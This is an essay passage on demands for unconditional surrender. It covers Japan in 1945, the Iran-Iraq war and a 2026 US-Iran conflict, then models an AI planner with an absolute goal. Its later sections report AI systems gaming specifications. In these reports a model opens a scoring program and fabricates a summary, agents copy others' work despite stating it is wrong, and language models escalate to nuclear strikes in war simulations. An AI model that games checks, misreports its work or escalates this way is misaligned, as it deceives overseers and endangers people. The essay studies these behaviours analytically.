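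A demand of this kind should be dropped when the alliance no longer needs it, but often it isn't, because by then the public has heard it many times as a matter of principle. Truman felt public pressure to keep the demand in the summer of 1945. To reassess whether the demand is still worthwhile, a cabinet (or an AI planner) has to know why it was made.

### The moral dispute

In 1956 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford's decision to give Truman an honorary degree. In her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree*, she called the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki murder, because Truman had chosen to kill innocent people as a means to his ends. She considered the demand for unconditional surrender the root of the evil, and wrote that an unlimited objective in war is "stupid and barbarous".

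Anscombe accepted that the bombs probably prevented an invasion and many more deaths. But she argued that the Allies had created this choice themselves by refusing to consider anything less than unconditional surrender. In her view, that refusal left them only terrible ways to end the war, and they then defended the bombings as necessary.

She assumed that Japan wanted to negotiate a peace, but its leaders had not agreed on any terms before 9 August. The demand is also less closely linked to the bombing than she suggests, since a government can demand unconditional surrender while keeping to lawful methods, and cities can be bombed for limited aims too. Her defenders can reply that the demand makes such bombing more tempting, because a government that has ruled out a settlement is under constant pressure to shorten the war by any means it has.

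The inequality can accommodate part of her view. If some methods are forbidden whatever they achieve, the government must estimate *m* and *q* using only the methods that remain. Suppose it could win in five months by burning cities but would need nine without doing so. In the first example the demand is worth seven months, so it passes the test only if the government is willing to commit murder, and a decent government would settle. But the inequality can't express why the killing is forbidden, because it allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any cost.

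A government also has to decide whose deaths belong in *c*. If it counts only its own soldiers, *c* will be much lower than if it also counts enemy conscripts and people living under enemy occupation. It has to count the losses of a second war in the same way, so a wider count does not automatically favour settling. In 1945 a wider count weighed against any delay, because so many people were dying each month in China and Southeast Asia.

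Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), accepts the demand for unconditional surrender against Germany but rejects it against Japan. He argues that a state resisting aggression may normally defeat the aggressor and take reasonable precautions against another attack, but has no right to remake the aggressor's government, which is the business of the people who live under it. He considers Nazism an exception because it threatened everything decent in human life, so the Allies were right to overthrow it rather than negotiate with it. He thinks Japan's rulers were engaged in more ordinary military expansion, so it was enough to defeat them. If conquering Japan required killing many thousands of civilians, he argues, the Americans had a duty to settle for less.

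Many people in China and Korea would find "ordinary" a strange description of Japan's war. Walzer could concede that point and still argue that Japan's conduct justified ending the empire and punishing the guilty, but not rewriting the constitution. A better reply is that Japan's constitution made it hard to do what Walzer allows, which is to restrain an aggressor's power to make war while leaving its domestic authority alone. The emperor, not the cabinet, commanded the armed forces, and a settlement that left this arrangement in place would have carried a high *r*. The Allies could have demanded only that this arrangement change, although Anami probably would not have seen much difference between that and demanding everything.

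The political philosopher John Rawls, who had served as an infantryman in the Pacific, reached a similar view in an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima and returned to it in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He held that a democratic people fights for a just and lasting peace, and that its conduct during the war should show the enemy's people what sort of peace that will be. He agreed that Nazi Germany was a special case, because Hitler recognised no possibility of a political relationship with his enemies. He did not think this was true of Japan, and he considered both the firebombing of its cities and the atomic bombs grave wrongs.

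He blamed a failure of statesmanship more than the phrase "unconditional surrender". He thought that the Americans owed the Japanese people an effective offer of negotiations before taking such drastic steps, and that Japan's leaders, under instruction from the emperor, might have responded to one.

The usual answer is that Japan's Supreme War Council would have refused an offer. That is quite likely for most of the summer, but it does not refute Rawls's argument, because a duty to make an offer does not depend on the other side accepting it. The stronger answer is that an early offer could have led to more deaths by encouraging the council to fight on, though that risk had shrunk by the last week of July.

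## What happens when total capitulation is demanded without an occupation to enforce it?

A government that demands total capitulation but can't occupy the enemy may fight on, give up the demand, or announce that the enemy has met it. Iran fought Iraq for six years after 1982 and then gave up its demand. Donald Trump demanded Iran's unconditional surrender in March 2026 and said in June that he probably had it, but within two weeks the two countries were exchanging strikes again. The Allies of 1945, by contrast, had planned to occupy Germany and Japan and had the armies to do it.

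### Iran's terms for Iraq

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, five days after President Saddam Hussein cancelled the border agreement he had signed with Iran in 1975. On 24 May 1982 the Iranians recaptured the port of Khorramshahr and took about 19,000 prisoners. In June Saddam offered a ceasefire and pulled his troops out of most of the Iranian land they still held. On 12 July the UN Security Council passed Resolution 514, which called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal to the international border. Iraq accepted the resolution, but Iran rejected it and launched an offensive towards Basra, Iraq's second city.

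Iran wanted Saddam removed, Iraq named as the aggressor, reparations of $100 billion or more, and the return of Shia Muslims whom Iraq had expelled. Newspapers reported that the Gulf monarchies would pay tens of billions of dollars to end the war, though Iranian officials later denied that anyone had made a firm offer. The two sides could have bargained over the money, but Saddam was not going to agree to his own removal, so someone would have had to overthrow him.

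The Iranians had good reason not to trust a man who had just broken a treaty with them. Even so, Ayatollah Khomeini apparently doubted at first that Iran should enter Iraq, until his commanders persuaded him. His son Ahmad and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, speaker of parliament at the time, later gave this account, but both had an interest in doing so because the invasion had gone badly.

Iran's leaders hoped that the Shia of southern Iraq would rise against Saddam, but few did, and Shia conscripts kept fighting in his army. The Iranians never took Basra, which is more than 400 kilometres from Baghdad. Their greatest success was capturing the Faw peninsula, at the head of the Gulf, in February 1986. In a winter offensive against Basra a year later, they suffered tens of thousands of casualties and gained a few kilometres of ground.

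Iran's Martyrs Foundation later counted about 190,000 Iranian dead for the whole war. The historian Pierre Razoux, in *The Iran-Iraq War* (2015), estimated that around 500,000 Iranians and 180,000 Iraqis were dead or missing. On either count, most of the Iranians probably died after June 1982, when Iran began sending massed infantry against prepared defences.

In July 1987 the Security Council passed Resolution 598, which again called for a ceasefire and withdrawal to the border, and Iraq said it would comply if Iran did. Iran neither accepted nor rejected it. Khomeini still called for Saddam's fall, but at the UN his diplomats were now arguing that an inquiry into who had started the war should come before the ceasefire.

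Then Iran began to lose. In the spring of 1988 Iraq fired nearly 200 missiles at Tehran and other cities, and in April it retook Faw in about two days. The US Navy, which was protecting Gulf shipping, sank or crippled several Iranian warships the same week. On 3 July an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

On 16 July, Khomeini gave his reasons for stopping in a letter to senior officials, which Rafsanjani published in 2006. The letter quotes Mohsen Rezaei, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, who expected no victories for five years. To attack after that, he wanted 350 infantry brigades, 2,500 tanks, 300 aircraft, and laser and atomic weapons. Economic officials had told Khomeini that the state could not pay even for the existing war. Rezaei had in effect revised two estimates in the previous section's inequality, the months of fighting left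 and the chance that the demand would succeed.

Iran accepted Resolution 598 two days later, and the ceasefire began on 20 August 1988. Iran received no reparations. In August 1990 Saddam accepted the 1975 border again because he needed his troops in Kuwait, and in December 1991 the UN secretary-general reported that Iraq had been responsible for the war. Saddam stayed in power until the United States invaded and occupied Iraq in 2003.

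### The demand of 6 March 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026) reports that Trump expected the campaign to last four to five weeks. On 2 March he said his four aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and its means of making them, destroy its navy, keep it from getting a nuclear weapon, and stop it from arming forces abroad.

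Four days later Trump wrote on Truth Social, "There will be no deal with Iran except UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER!" In the same post, he promised that the United States and its partners would rebuild the country after the surrender and "the selection of a GREAT & ACCEPTABLE Leader(s)" (Washington Examiner, *Trump says there will be no deal with Iran*, 2026).

Trump loosened the demand within hours. He told Axios (2026) by phone that Iran might announce its surrender, or might have nobody and nothing left to fight with. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Iran would be in a state of unconditional surrender once Trump determined that it no longer posed a threat and that the operation had met its goals. According to the AFP report at SpaceWar, she added, "whether they say it themselves or not".

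Leavitt's version is looser than any of the three readings of the Second World War, because Iran could meet it without doing or signing anything. Trump alone would decide when Iran had surrendered, so he could end the war whenever he liked. On 11 March he was already saying there was almost nothing left to bomb and the war would end soon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s evolving stance on Iran ‘unconditional surrender’* (2026).

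Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli expert on Iran, took the original post literally. He told Axios that because the regime would not surrender, the campaign would have to continue until the regime collapsed, and that anything less would effectively count as failure.

### The June memorandum

Pakistan mediated a ceasefire, which began on 8 April. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. After talks in Islamabad failed, the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June the two governments agreed on a 14-point memorandum.

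Accounts differ on who signed the agreement and when. Turan (2026) reported on 15 June, in *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz*, that Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Iran's parliament speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had signed. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) gives the date as 17 June and the signatories as Trump, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, and Pakistan's prime minister.

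The table sets Trump's aims in March beside the terms in The Media Line's *Read the Full Text of the US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*.

| Subject | Trump in March | Memorandum in June |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's leaders | "Great and acceptable" ones, after a surrender | Neither country interferes in the other's internal affairs |
| Nuclear weapons | Iran can never obtain one | Iran reaffirms that it will not; the two sides will agree later on how to dispose of its enriched uranium, at least by diluting it on site under inspection |
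| Missiles | Destroy them and the means of making them | No mention |
| Armed groups abroad | Iran stops arming and funding them | Fighting ends on all fronts, including Lebanon; no mention of arms or funding |
| Rebuilding Iran | After the surrender | A plan worth at least $300 billion, as part of a final deal |

The United States also agreed to lift its blockade within 30 days, allow Iranian oil sales immediately and make frozen Iranian funds available. Iran was to clear mines and use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships through the strait free of charge for 60 days, while the two governments negotiated a final deal.

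This was a settlement. When Marc Caputo of Axios (2026) told Trump that it didn't look like unconditional surrender, Trump answered, "Well, it really probably is unconditional surrender," and pointed to Iran's sunken navy, ruined air force and dead leaders. Explaining why he had stopped, he said he could have bombed for another two or three weeks, but without ground troops the same leaders would probably come out of their caves afterwards, and the strait would have stayed shut. He also thought a longer war could have caused a worldwide depression. A source told Axios (2026) that he had been worrying in private that the world's petroleum reserves were running dry.

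Trump's critics compared the memorandum with his demand for unconditional surrender. Stephen N R, in *Trump demanded unconditional surrender. Iran forced a deal*, quotes the Republican senator Bill Cassidy, who called the war "the worst foreign policy blunder in decades". He also quotes the former secretary of state Antony Blinken, who thought the ceasefire's only achievement was the likely reopening of the strait, which had been open before the war. The Republican senator Ted Cruz said Trump was getting very poor advice, according to Mediaite's *Reporter Gobsmacked as Trump Claims He Got ‘Unconditional Surrender’ From Iran*. CNN reported, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that a significant bloc of Republican senators openly doubted the terms.

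The administration defended the agreement by saying that Iran would have to earn its rewards. One senior official, quoted in International Business Times' *US Releases 14-Point Memorandum of Understanding with Iran*, called it a "dial" that would give Iran more relief the better it behaved. Under the text, the reconstruction money and the end of sanctions did depend on a final deal, but Iran could resume oil sales immediately.

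Some Iranians thought their own side had capitulated. *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US* (Turani, 2026) describes hardliners chanting death threats against Ghalibaf and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said he had authorised the agreement despite reservations.

### From June to December

On 25 June an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the strait, setting off several days of strikes and counterstrikes. The two sides then agreed to stop and resume talks, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). The truce lasted little more than a week. After attacks on three more ships, American forces hit over 80 targets in Iran and the Treasury restored the oil sanctions, according to Mint's *Trump calls Iran govt ‘cancer’*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards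 claimed to have struck 85 American military targets in Bahrain and Kuwait. On 8 July Trump said that as far as he was concerned the memorandum was over.

The two governments had read the clause on Hormuz differently. According to The Media Line's *US-Iran Deal Unravels as Missiles and Sanctions Return*, Washington thought Iran had agreed to let ships pass without interference, while Iranian officials apparently thought traffic remained under their authority. The wording allowed both readings. Iran had promised to arrange safe passage, which might well include telling ships which route to take, and the memorandum left the strait's future administration to talks between Iran and Oman.

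In August Trump turned to what he called economic warfare, mainly a renewed blockade. By mid-November the dispute was about who should move first. *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that Iran wanted the blockade lifted, its assets released and its oil sales restored before substantive talks. Washington wanted simultaneous steps, with nuclear commitments it could verify from the outset. European and other Western officials said that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably buried deep under a mountain near Natanz, and Iran refused to readmit inspectors while the war continued.

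Trump no longer talks about surrender. On 20 November he said Iran would not make a deal "acceptable to me", according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026), which also cites a CBS report that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive. Al Bayan's *ترامب نحو إبرام اتفاق دائم مع إيران* quotes him as saying that he had never cared much about changing the regime.

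On 1 December there was still no agreement, but a Qatari official said that mediators were still passing messages (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). The American blockade continued, and US forces were helping tankers through the strait. Two days earlier, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had said that two oil tankers hit mines there.

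### Fighting on, giving up, declaring victory

Continuing to fight for total capitulation makes sense only while there is a real chance of enforcing it. Iran's leaders could believe they had that chance in the summer of 1982, when Iraq's army was in retreat. This was much harder to believe after several failed offensives, but they kept attacking until the commander of the Revolutionary Guards told them what they would need to win.

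Giving up openly was humiliating for Khomeini, but it worked. Both governments knew what they had accepted, and Iran and Iraq have not fought another war since. It also helped that Khomeini had no superior and could take responsibility himself. An official who proposed the same thing in 1984 would have risked his career, and perhaps his life.

Declaring the demand satisfied is quicker, and a leader can do it without admitting a mistake. But the enemy may not think it has surrendered. Washington and Tokyo also described the surrender of 1945 differently, but MacArthur could settle any dispute by giving an order. In July 2026 nobody could give such an order about Hormuz, so both sides returned to force. Trump's claim of surrender did not cause the collapse, because an agreement he had honestly called a compromise would have contained the same clause.

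### Did either demand lengthen the war?

The Iran-Iraq war offers strong evidence that demanding total capitulation can prolong a war. Historians have to guess whether Japan would have accepted a better offer in 1945, but in 1982 Iraq was publicly asking to stop, on a border very close to the one Iran accepted in 1988. Iran's conditions were the main obstacle, and the war continued for about six more years. The demand for Saddam's removal doesn't account for all of that time, since Iran also wanted reparations, and in the last year it held out mainly over who was to blame for the war. A ceasefire in 1982 might also have failed, since Saddam might have attacked Iran again.

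There is little sign that Trump's demand of March 2026 lengthened the fighting that spring. Oman Observer's *Trump demands 'unconditional surrender' by Iran* (2026) warned that it could mean a much longer war if he persisted, but he didn't. Washington was also already refusing to negotiate. On 5 March, the day before the demand, Trump said Iran was "too late" to talk, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Arab foreign ministers to expect several more weeks of war, according to Axios. The bombing stopped after about 40 days, roughly a week later than Trump had originally forecast, and the extra week may have had other causes.

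The demand explains even less of what has happened since April. The two sides have argued about the strait, the blockade, sanctions and uranium, and they would have had to settle those questions even if Trump had never mentioned surrender.

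## What would an AI planner do with an absolute termination condition?

An AI planner with total surrender as its only goal state would refuse every settlement as long as it calculated any chance of winning, however small, and however many people the attempt would kill. It would do this even if its software worked correctly, because the refusal follows in a few lines of arithmetic from a standard way planning researchers write such an instruction. The planner would also need a definition of surrender. For Japan in 1945, one reasonable definition was met in mid-August, others were met in September, and one was never met.

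### States, costs and dead ends

A planning problem has a set of states, which are the situations the planner can be in. In each state the planner chooses an action, which has a cost and leads to one of several states, each with a given probability. Some states are goal states, and once the planner reaches one it stays there and adds no further cost. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the planner looks for the policy that reaches a goal state at the lowest average total cost.

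The textbook version assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. In a war, this would mean that victory is always achievable. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) dropped this assumption in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical name for this kind of problem.) They define a dead end as a state from which no policy can reach the goal, such as when an aircraft has crashed in a storm.

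A planner that can't guarantee avoiding dead ends needs a measure of how bad they are. Kolobov and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, a man remembers on the day of a concert in another city that he has an expensive ticket for it. He can hire a jet or take a much cheaper flight with a connection he may well miss. Missing the concert would cost him only the price of the ticket, so he should take the cheaper flight. In the second, climbers on Mount Everest put an infinite value on their own lives. Every route carries some risk of death, so every route has an infinite expected cost, and comparing costs can't help them choose. In such cases the planner first finds the policies with the highest probability of success, and uses cost only to choose between policies that tie.

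A war with an absolute termination condition is in the same class as the Everest climb. We can call a planner with that condition the absolute planner, and one that may stop before meeting it for a finite penalty, *D*, the finite-penalty planner.

The absolute planner ranks a settlement equally with the destruction of its own country, because the chance of the enemy's unconditional surrender is zero after either. A settlement rules out that surrender because a government that keeps its promises to the enemy can't later obtain a surrender without promises.

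### A million lives for a 2 percent chance

Suppose that fighting on would kill 1,000,000 people and has a 2 percent chance of bringing full surrender. A settlement is available now, without further deaths, and it will still be available if the campaign fails.

The absolute planner keeps fighting because a 2 percent chance is better than zero. It would do the same if the campaign killed ten million people, or if the chance were one in a million.

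The priced planner counts stopping short as a loss of *D*, measured in lives. Settling now costs *D*. Fighting on costs 1,000,000 lives for certain, plus *D* in the 98 percent of cases in which the campaign fails. So it fights on only if

1,000,000 + 0.98*D* < *D*,

which means that *D* must be more than 50,000,000. The table keeps the cost of the campaign at a million lives and changes the odds.

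| Chance of full surrender | The priced planner fights on only if *D* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 million |
| 10 percent | 10 million |
| 2 percent | 50 million |
| 0.5 percent | 200 million |
| 0.01 percent | 10 billion |

The absolute planner fights on in every row, so an absolute condition is in effect an infinite *D*. Justifying that choice in the last row would require a penalty larger than the world's population of about eight billion, so no accurate count of lives could justify the campaign at those odds.

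This *D* corresponds to *rL* in the earlier inequality *mc* < *qrL*, where *rL* was the expected loss from a second war. The Second World War killed about 70 million people. For *D* to exceed 50 million, the probability that a settlement would lead to another war of that size would have to be above 70 percent. A cabinet can debate whether the probability is that high for a particular enemy, but setting *D* to infinity leaves no such estimate to debate.

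The absolute planner also chooses badly between ways of fighting. Suppose a second plan would raise the chance of surrender from 2 percent to 2.1 percent, but 10 million people would die, nine million more than under the first plan. The absolute planner would adopt it, while the priced planner would do so only if *D* were above nine billion.

The planner can ignore losses in failed runs. When two policies have the same chance of success, Kolobov and colleagues compare their costs only over the runs that reach the goal. Two campaigns that each failed 98 times in 100 would therefore tie if they killed equal numbers in victory, even if one killed five times as many people as the other in defeat. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes another criterion, which still ranks policies first by their probability of success but counts the cost of failed runs up to the point where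 success becomes impossible, when a "giving up" action ends the run. That would prevent further killing once success was impossible, but it does nothing while the chance is above zero. In a real war, almost nobody could show that the chance had reached zero, because the enemy government might always collapse next week.

### Why a finite number may not help

Under the rule in Kolobov and colleagues, the priced planner doesn't have to wait for a dead end. It stops, at a cost of *D*, as soon as the expected cost of continuing reaches *D*. They prove that this is equivalent to adding one action, the settlement in the war example, to an ordinary planning problem. The action is available in every state, leads straight to a goal state and costs *D*.

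They also prove that there is always a finite penalty above which a planner chooses exactly the same policies as it would under an absolute condition. With only the first campaign and the settlement to choose from, that threshold is 50 million. Adding the 2.1 percent plan raises it to nine billion. So an official who enters a trillion to make sure the software gives the aim enough weight has given it an absolute condition without saying so.

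Engineers also have a practical reason to use a finite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues tried both versions on 21 standard test problems. The finite version was at least ten times faster to solve, and a penalty of 500 was enough to produce a policy that was also optimal for the infinite version. They knew of no principled way to choose the penalty, *D*, but found it easy to guess a large enough value by looking at each problem. They only needed a number large enough to imitate infinity, whereas a government should base its number on its estimate of the harm a settlement would do.

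Deaths can also exceed *D*. Suppose the planner can repeat the campaign indefinitely, with the same losses and the same 2 percent chance of success each time. It would need 50 campaigns on average, which would kill 50 million people. That is less than a *D* of 60 million, so it begins. After each failure it faces the same choice and begins again. There is about a 30 percent chance that the first 60 campaigns all fail. In that case, 60 million people have died to avoid a penalty of 60 million, and the planner still starts another campaign. The remedy, as with the government that always expects to win in five months, is to treat the failures as evidence that the chance was lower than 2 percent all along.

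### On which day did Japan surrender?

The example treats "full surrender" as one state that the planner recognises when it gets there. In 1945, at least four different outcomes could have counted as full surrender, and each had some support in Washington or among American voters. The table lists them against three dates.

| Definition | 10 August | 14 August | 2 September | The planner stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
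| Japan's forces have orders to surrender | No | No, the emperor is only "prepared" to give them | Yes | 2 September |
| The government accepts without reservation | No, it reserves the emperor's prerogatives | Yes, in Truman's judgement | Yes | 14 August |
| The victor holds supreme authority | No | No, though MacArthur has been appointed | Yes | 2 September |
| The head of state has been removed | No | No | No | On none of these dates |

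Japan's first offer met none of them. It carried the reservation about the emperor, and the army had no orders to stop. In the early hours of 12 August, Japanese-controlled radio in Singapore was still broadcasting a proclamation in Anami's name about fighting to the bitter end, with no mention of surrender terms, according to a Reuters report in the Manawatu Times, *Will Fight Sacred War to Bitter End* (1945).

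By 14 August the reservation had gone, so a planner waiting for an unqualified acceptance would have stopped that evening. The note was less definite about the army, since in the text at the Truman Library (1945) the emperor only "is prepared to issue his commands" to his forces to stop fighting and give up their arms. By 16 August he had ordered an end to hostilities, according to Papers Past's *Japanese News Agency Report Occupation Plans Under Way*, but the order to surrender came only on 2 September, when DocsTeach's *Instrument of Surrender* commanded Imperial Headquarters to tell every commander, wherever he was, to surrender unconditionally. In *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers*, Truman had supplied the wording of that order, which listed the Allied commander to whom each Japanese army should surrender.

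The moment when the victor gained supreme authority is harder to date. The Byrnes note placed the emperor under the Supreme Commander from the moment of surrender but did not define that moment. The Hindusthan Standard reported that MacArthur had ordered the Japanese government by wireless to cease hostilities and send a representative to Manila. But on 16 August he was still waiting for Tokyo to answer with a date for the ceasefire, so he did not yet have supreme authority.

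The surrender signed on 2 September 1945 met the condition of unconditional surrender only on a generous reading. MacArthur ruled through Japanese ministers, whereas in the State Department's July version the Allies governed Japan themselves. A planner using that version would not have met its termination condition, even though American troops were landing unopposed.

A planner told to remove Japan's head of state would not have met its termination condition while Hirohito reigned, which he did until 1989. It might well have tried to kill him in mid-August 1945, when he was the only person whose orders the armies in China and Southeast Asia would obey.

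The signing came nineteen days after the acceptance. Either could sensibly define surrender, but a planner that used the signing would have continued the war for those nineteen days. At the earlier rough estimate of 3,000 to 8,000 deaths a day, between 57,000 and 152,000 more people would have died.

Truman avoided the problem by using more than one test. On 14 August he announced that Allied forces had orders to suspend offensive action, but that he would not proclaim victory until the surrender was signed. He could have resumed the war if the Japanese government had backed out, and that night officers occupied the palace grounds to try to force it to do so. In the standard planning formalism a goal state is permanent, so a planner that counted the Japanese note as the goal would have had no plan for the revolt.

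The Soviet Union applied a stricter test that week. Its chief of staff, General Aleksei Antonov, announced that the emperor's statement was only a general declaration and that the Soviet offensive would continue until Japanese troops laid down their arms.

### Meeting the words and missing the purpose

A planner can also do too little. AI researchers use the term specification gaming for behaviour that scores well by the stated measure but isn't what people wanted. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested AI models in eight settings that made such behaviour possible. In one, a model had to complete a list of tasks and save the answers in a file. One task was to summarise an article, but the article's file was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file was empty and opened the scoring program,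 which checked only the format of the answers. It then made up a summary in the correct format.

A planner could produce a surrender in much the same way. If the test is acceptance by a government, it could find a minister who will sign but whom nobody obeys. If the test is an order to the troops, it could have a captured general read one out on the radio. Removing the head of state may be the easiest condition to meet without ending the war. The bombing of 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, but Iran replaced him and fought on. A planner told to remove him would have stopped at his death, while the missiles, the uranium and the Strait of Hormuz were still in dispute.

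People do this too, as the White House did when it left Trump to decide whether Iran had surrendered. The Allies were more careful at Potsdam. They asked Japan to proclaim its surrender and also to give "proper and adequate assurances" of good faith (Department of State text), so a proclamation alone would not have been enough.

AI models appear more likely to try to cheat on harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested frontier coding models, not including OpenAI's GPT models, on hard problems they had not seen before. Nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching a project's history for the official fix, and the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Total surrender is about the hardest goal anyone can set in a war, so an AI planner told to achieve it would have more reason than most to look for a shortcut.

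Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models gamed their instructions much less when they could "bail out" of a task they were unable to do, though some still did. The priced planner can also bail out, at a penalty of *D*, so it may be less likely to fake a victory as well as less likely to fight forever. But this result comes from coding puzzles, so it is weak evidence about how a planner would behave in a war.

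The researchers also trace the habit to training. They compared four pairs of open models. One model in each pair had received additional reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and this raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. If that pattern holds more widely, developers who train a planner harder to win could also make it more likely to meet the formal condition for winning without actually winning.

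### What the arithmetic leaves out

The absolute planner has no information about surrender beyond the test it has been given. A planner built on a language model would have been trained on a great deal of writing about wars and about what governments mean when they make demands. Told to accept only unconditional surrender, it might well answer that hardly anyone who says this wants a million people to die for a 2 percent chance. It might also stop on 14 August, as Truman did, without needing a definition of unconditional surrender. The analogy with the absolute planner is weakest here and will probably weaken further as models improve.

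An AI that understands what people want may still not act on it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents assignments that clearly called for honest work but left them opportunities to cheat. In one, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could judge the model's abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it went looking for a colleague's submission mentioned in a log. It wrote that copying the work would misrepresent what it could do and that it shouldn't look at the file, then opened the file with its next command.

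Across nine agents, the average rate of cheating ranged from about 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 78 percent for Grok 4.7. This wide spread suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce cheating. Reminding the agents to be honest often helped, but not reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored worse after a reminder to do its own work. These rates come from planted temptations in mathematics, office work, games and similar settings, so they can't be applied to military planning, which researchers have studied more directly through simulated wars.

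People may also keep the decision to stop. Truman made a judgement on 14 August when he said he deemed the reply a full acceptance, and a cabinet could overrule its planner in the same way. That would prevent the worst case, in which software pursues the 2 percent by itself. But the cabinet has to know it has a choice. An absolute planner classes every settlement as a failure, so it would never propose one, and ministers working from its list of options would see only different ways of continuing the war. The priced planner would at least have to show them *D*, the chance of success and the expected deaths.

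The formalism includes chances but no enemy, so it leaves out the best argument for an absolute condition, which is that it may make an enemy give in sooner. Anami and Umezu were counting on the Americans to tire of losses on Kyushu. If they had known their opponent could never tire, they would have had nothing to gain from a battle there and might have given in sooner. The argument requires that the enemy's leaders learn of the planner's instruction, believe it, and care more about their country's losses than about their own survival. Hitler would have met the first two requirements and fought on anyway. If the threat fails, a planner with an absolute condition has to carry it out, whatever the odds.

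## Do language models settle or fight on in simulated wars?

Language models have mostly fought on in published simulations of war, even when they could have surrendered or made peace. In one tournament they made no concession in about 650 decisions, and in another they accepted 7 of 119 offers to stop or pause the fighting. But they had little to gain by settling in either game, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would advise a government to do.

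Early studies tested whether models escalate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them from 2024. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations, and most of the models escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Researchers have since had models play longer games against each other, and in two studies from 2026 a side could give in.

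### Thirty options and no concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, each led by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint to a ceasefire proposal to complete surrender with reparations. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was wider. A game ended when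 one side's territorial lead reached a set limit, a side surrendered, both launched all-out nuclear war on the same turn, or time ran out.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to earlier positions, which they chose 45 times. Claude threatened enemy cities and demanded surrender in nearly two-thirds of its games, but no opponent surrendered. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns, but the side slowly losing ground conceded nothing.

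The models' threats are weak evidence against the argument that an enemy will give in sooner if it knows its opponent cannot relent. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them. But GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often did less than it had threatened, so its opponents had good reason to ignore it.

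Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for models to learn to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of his game offer a simpler explanation. Territory decided the result, so a model could not improve its result by saving lives, and any concession gave territory to the opponent. The game also could not end in a ceasefire, even if both sides proposed one.

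The scenarios also gave the models reasons not to back down. In one, showing weakness would set off a wave of defections among their allies. In another, the enemy wanted to overthrow their government, and its leaders could be executed if they lost, which is close to what the German and Japanese leaders of 1945 expected from unconditional surrender. That scenario also included the line "all options must be considered". A model that refuses to concede after reading this may just be following its briefing.

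### What a deadline does

Nine of the games could run for 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Against rivals, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, but went as far as threatening cities when there was one. In a contest over mining rights, whoever held more land at the end would win outright, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical strike and won.

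GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents raised a less extreme choice to the top of the escalation scale. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once. Unlike GPT-5.2, Claude did better without a deadline, winning all six of its games against rivals, compared with two of six when there was one.

The two sets of games differed in their stories as well as in whether they had a deadline. In one of the deadline scenarios, for example, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

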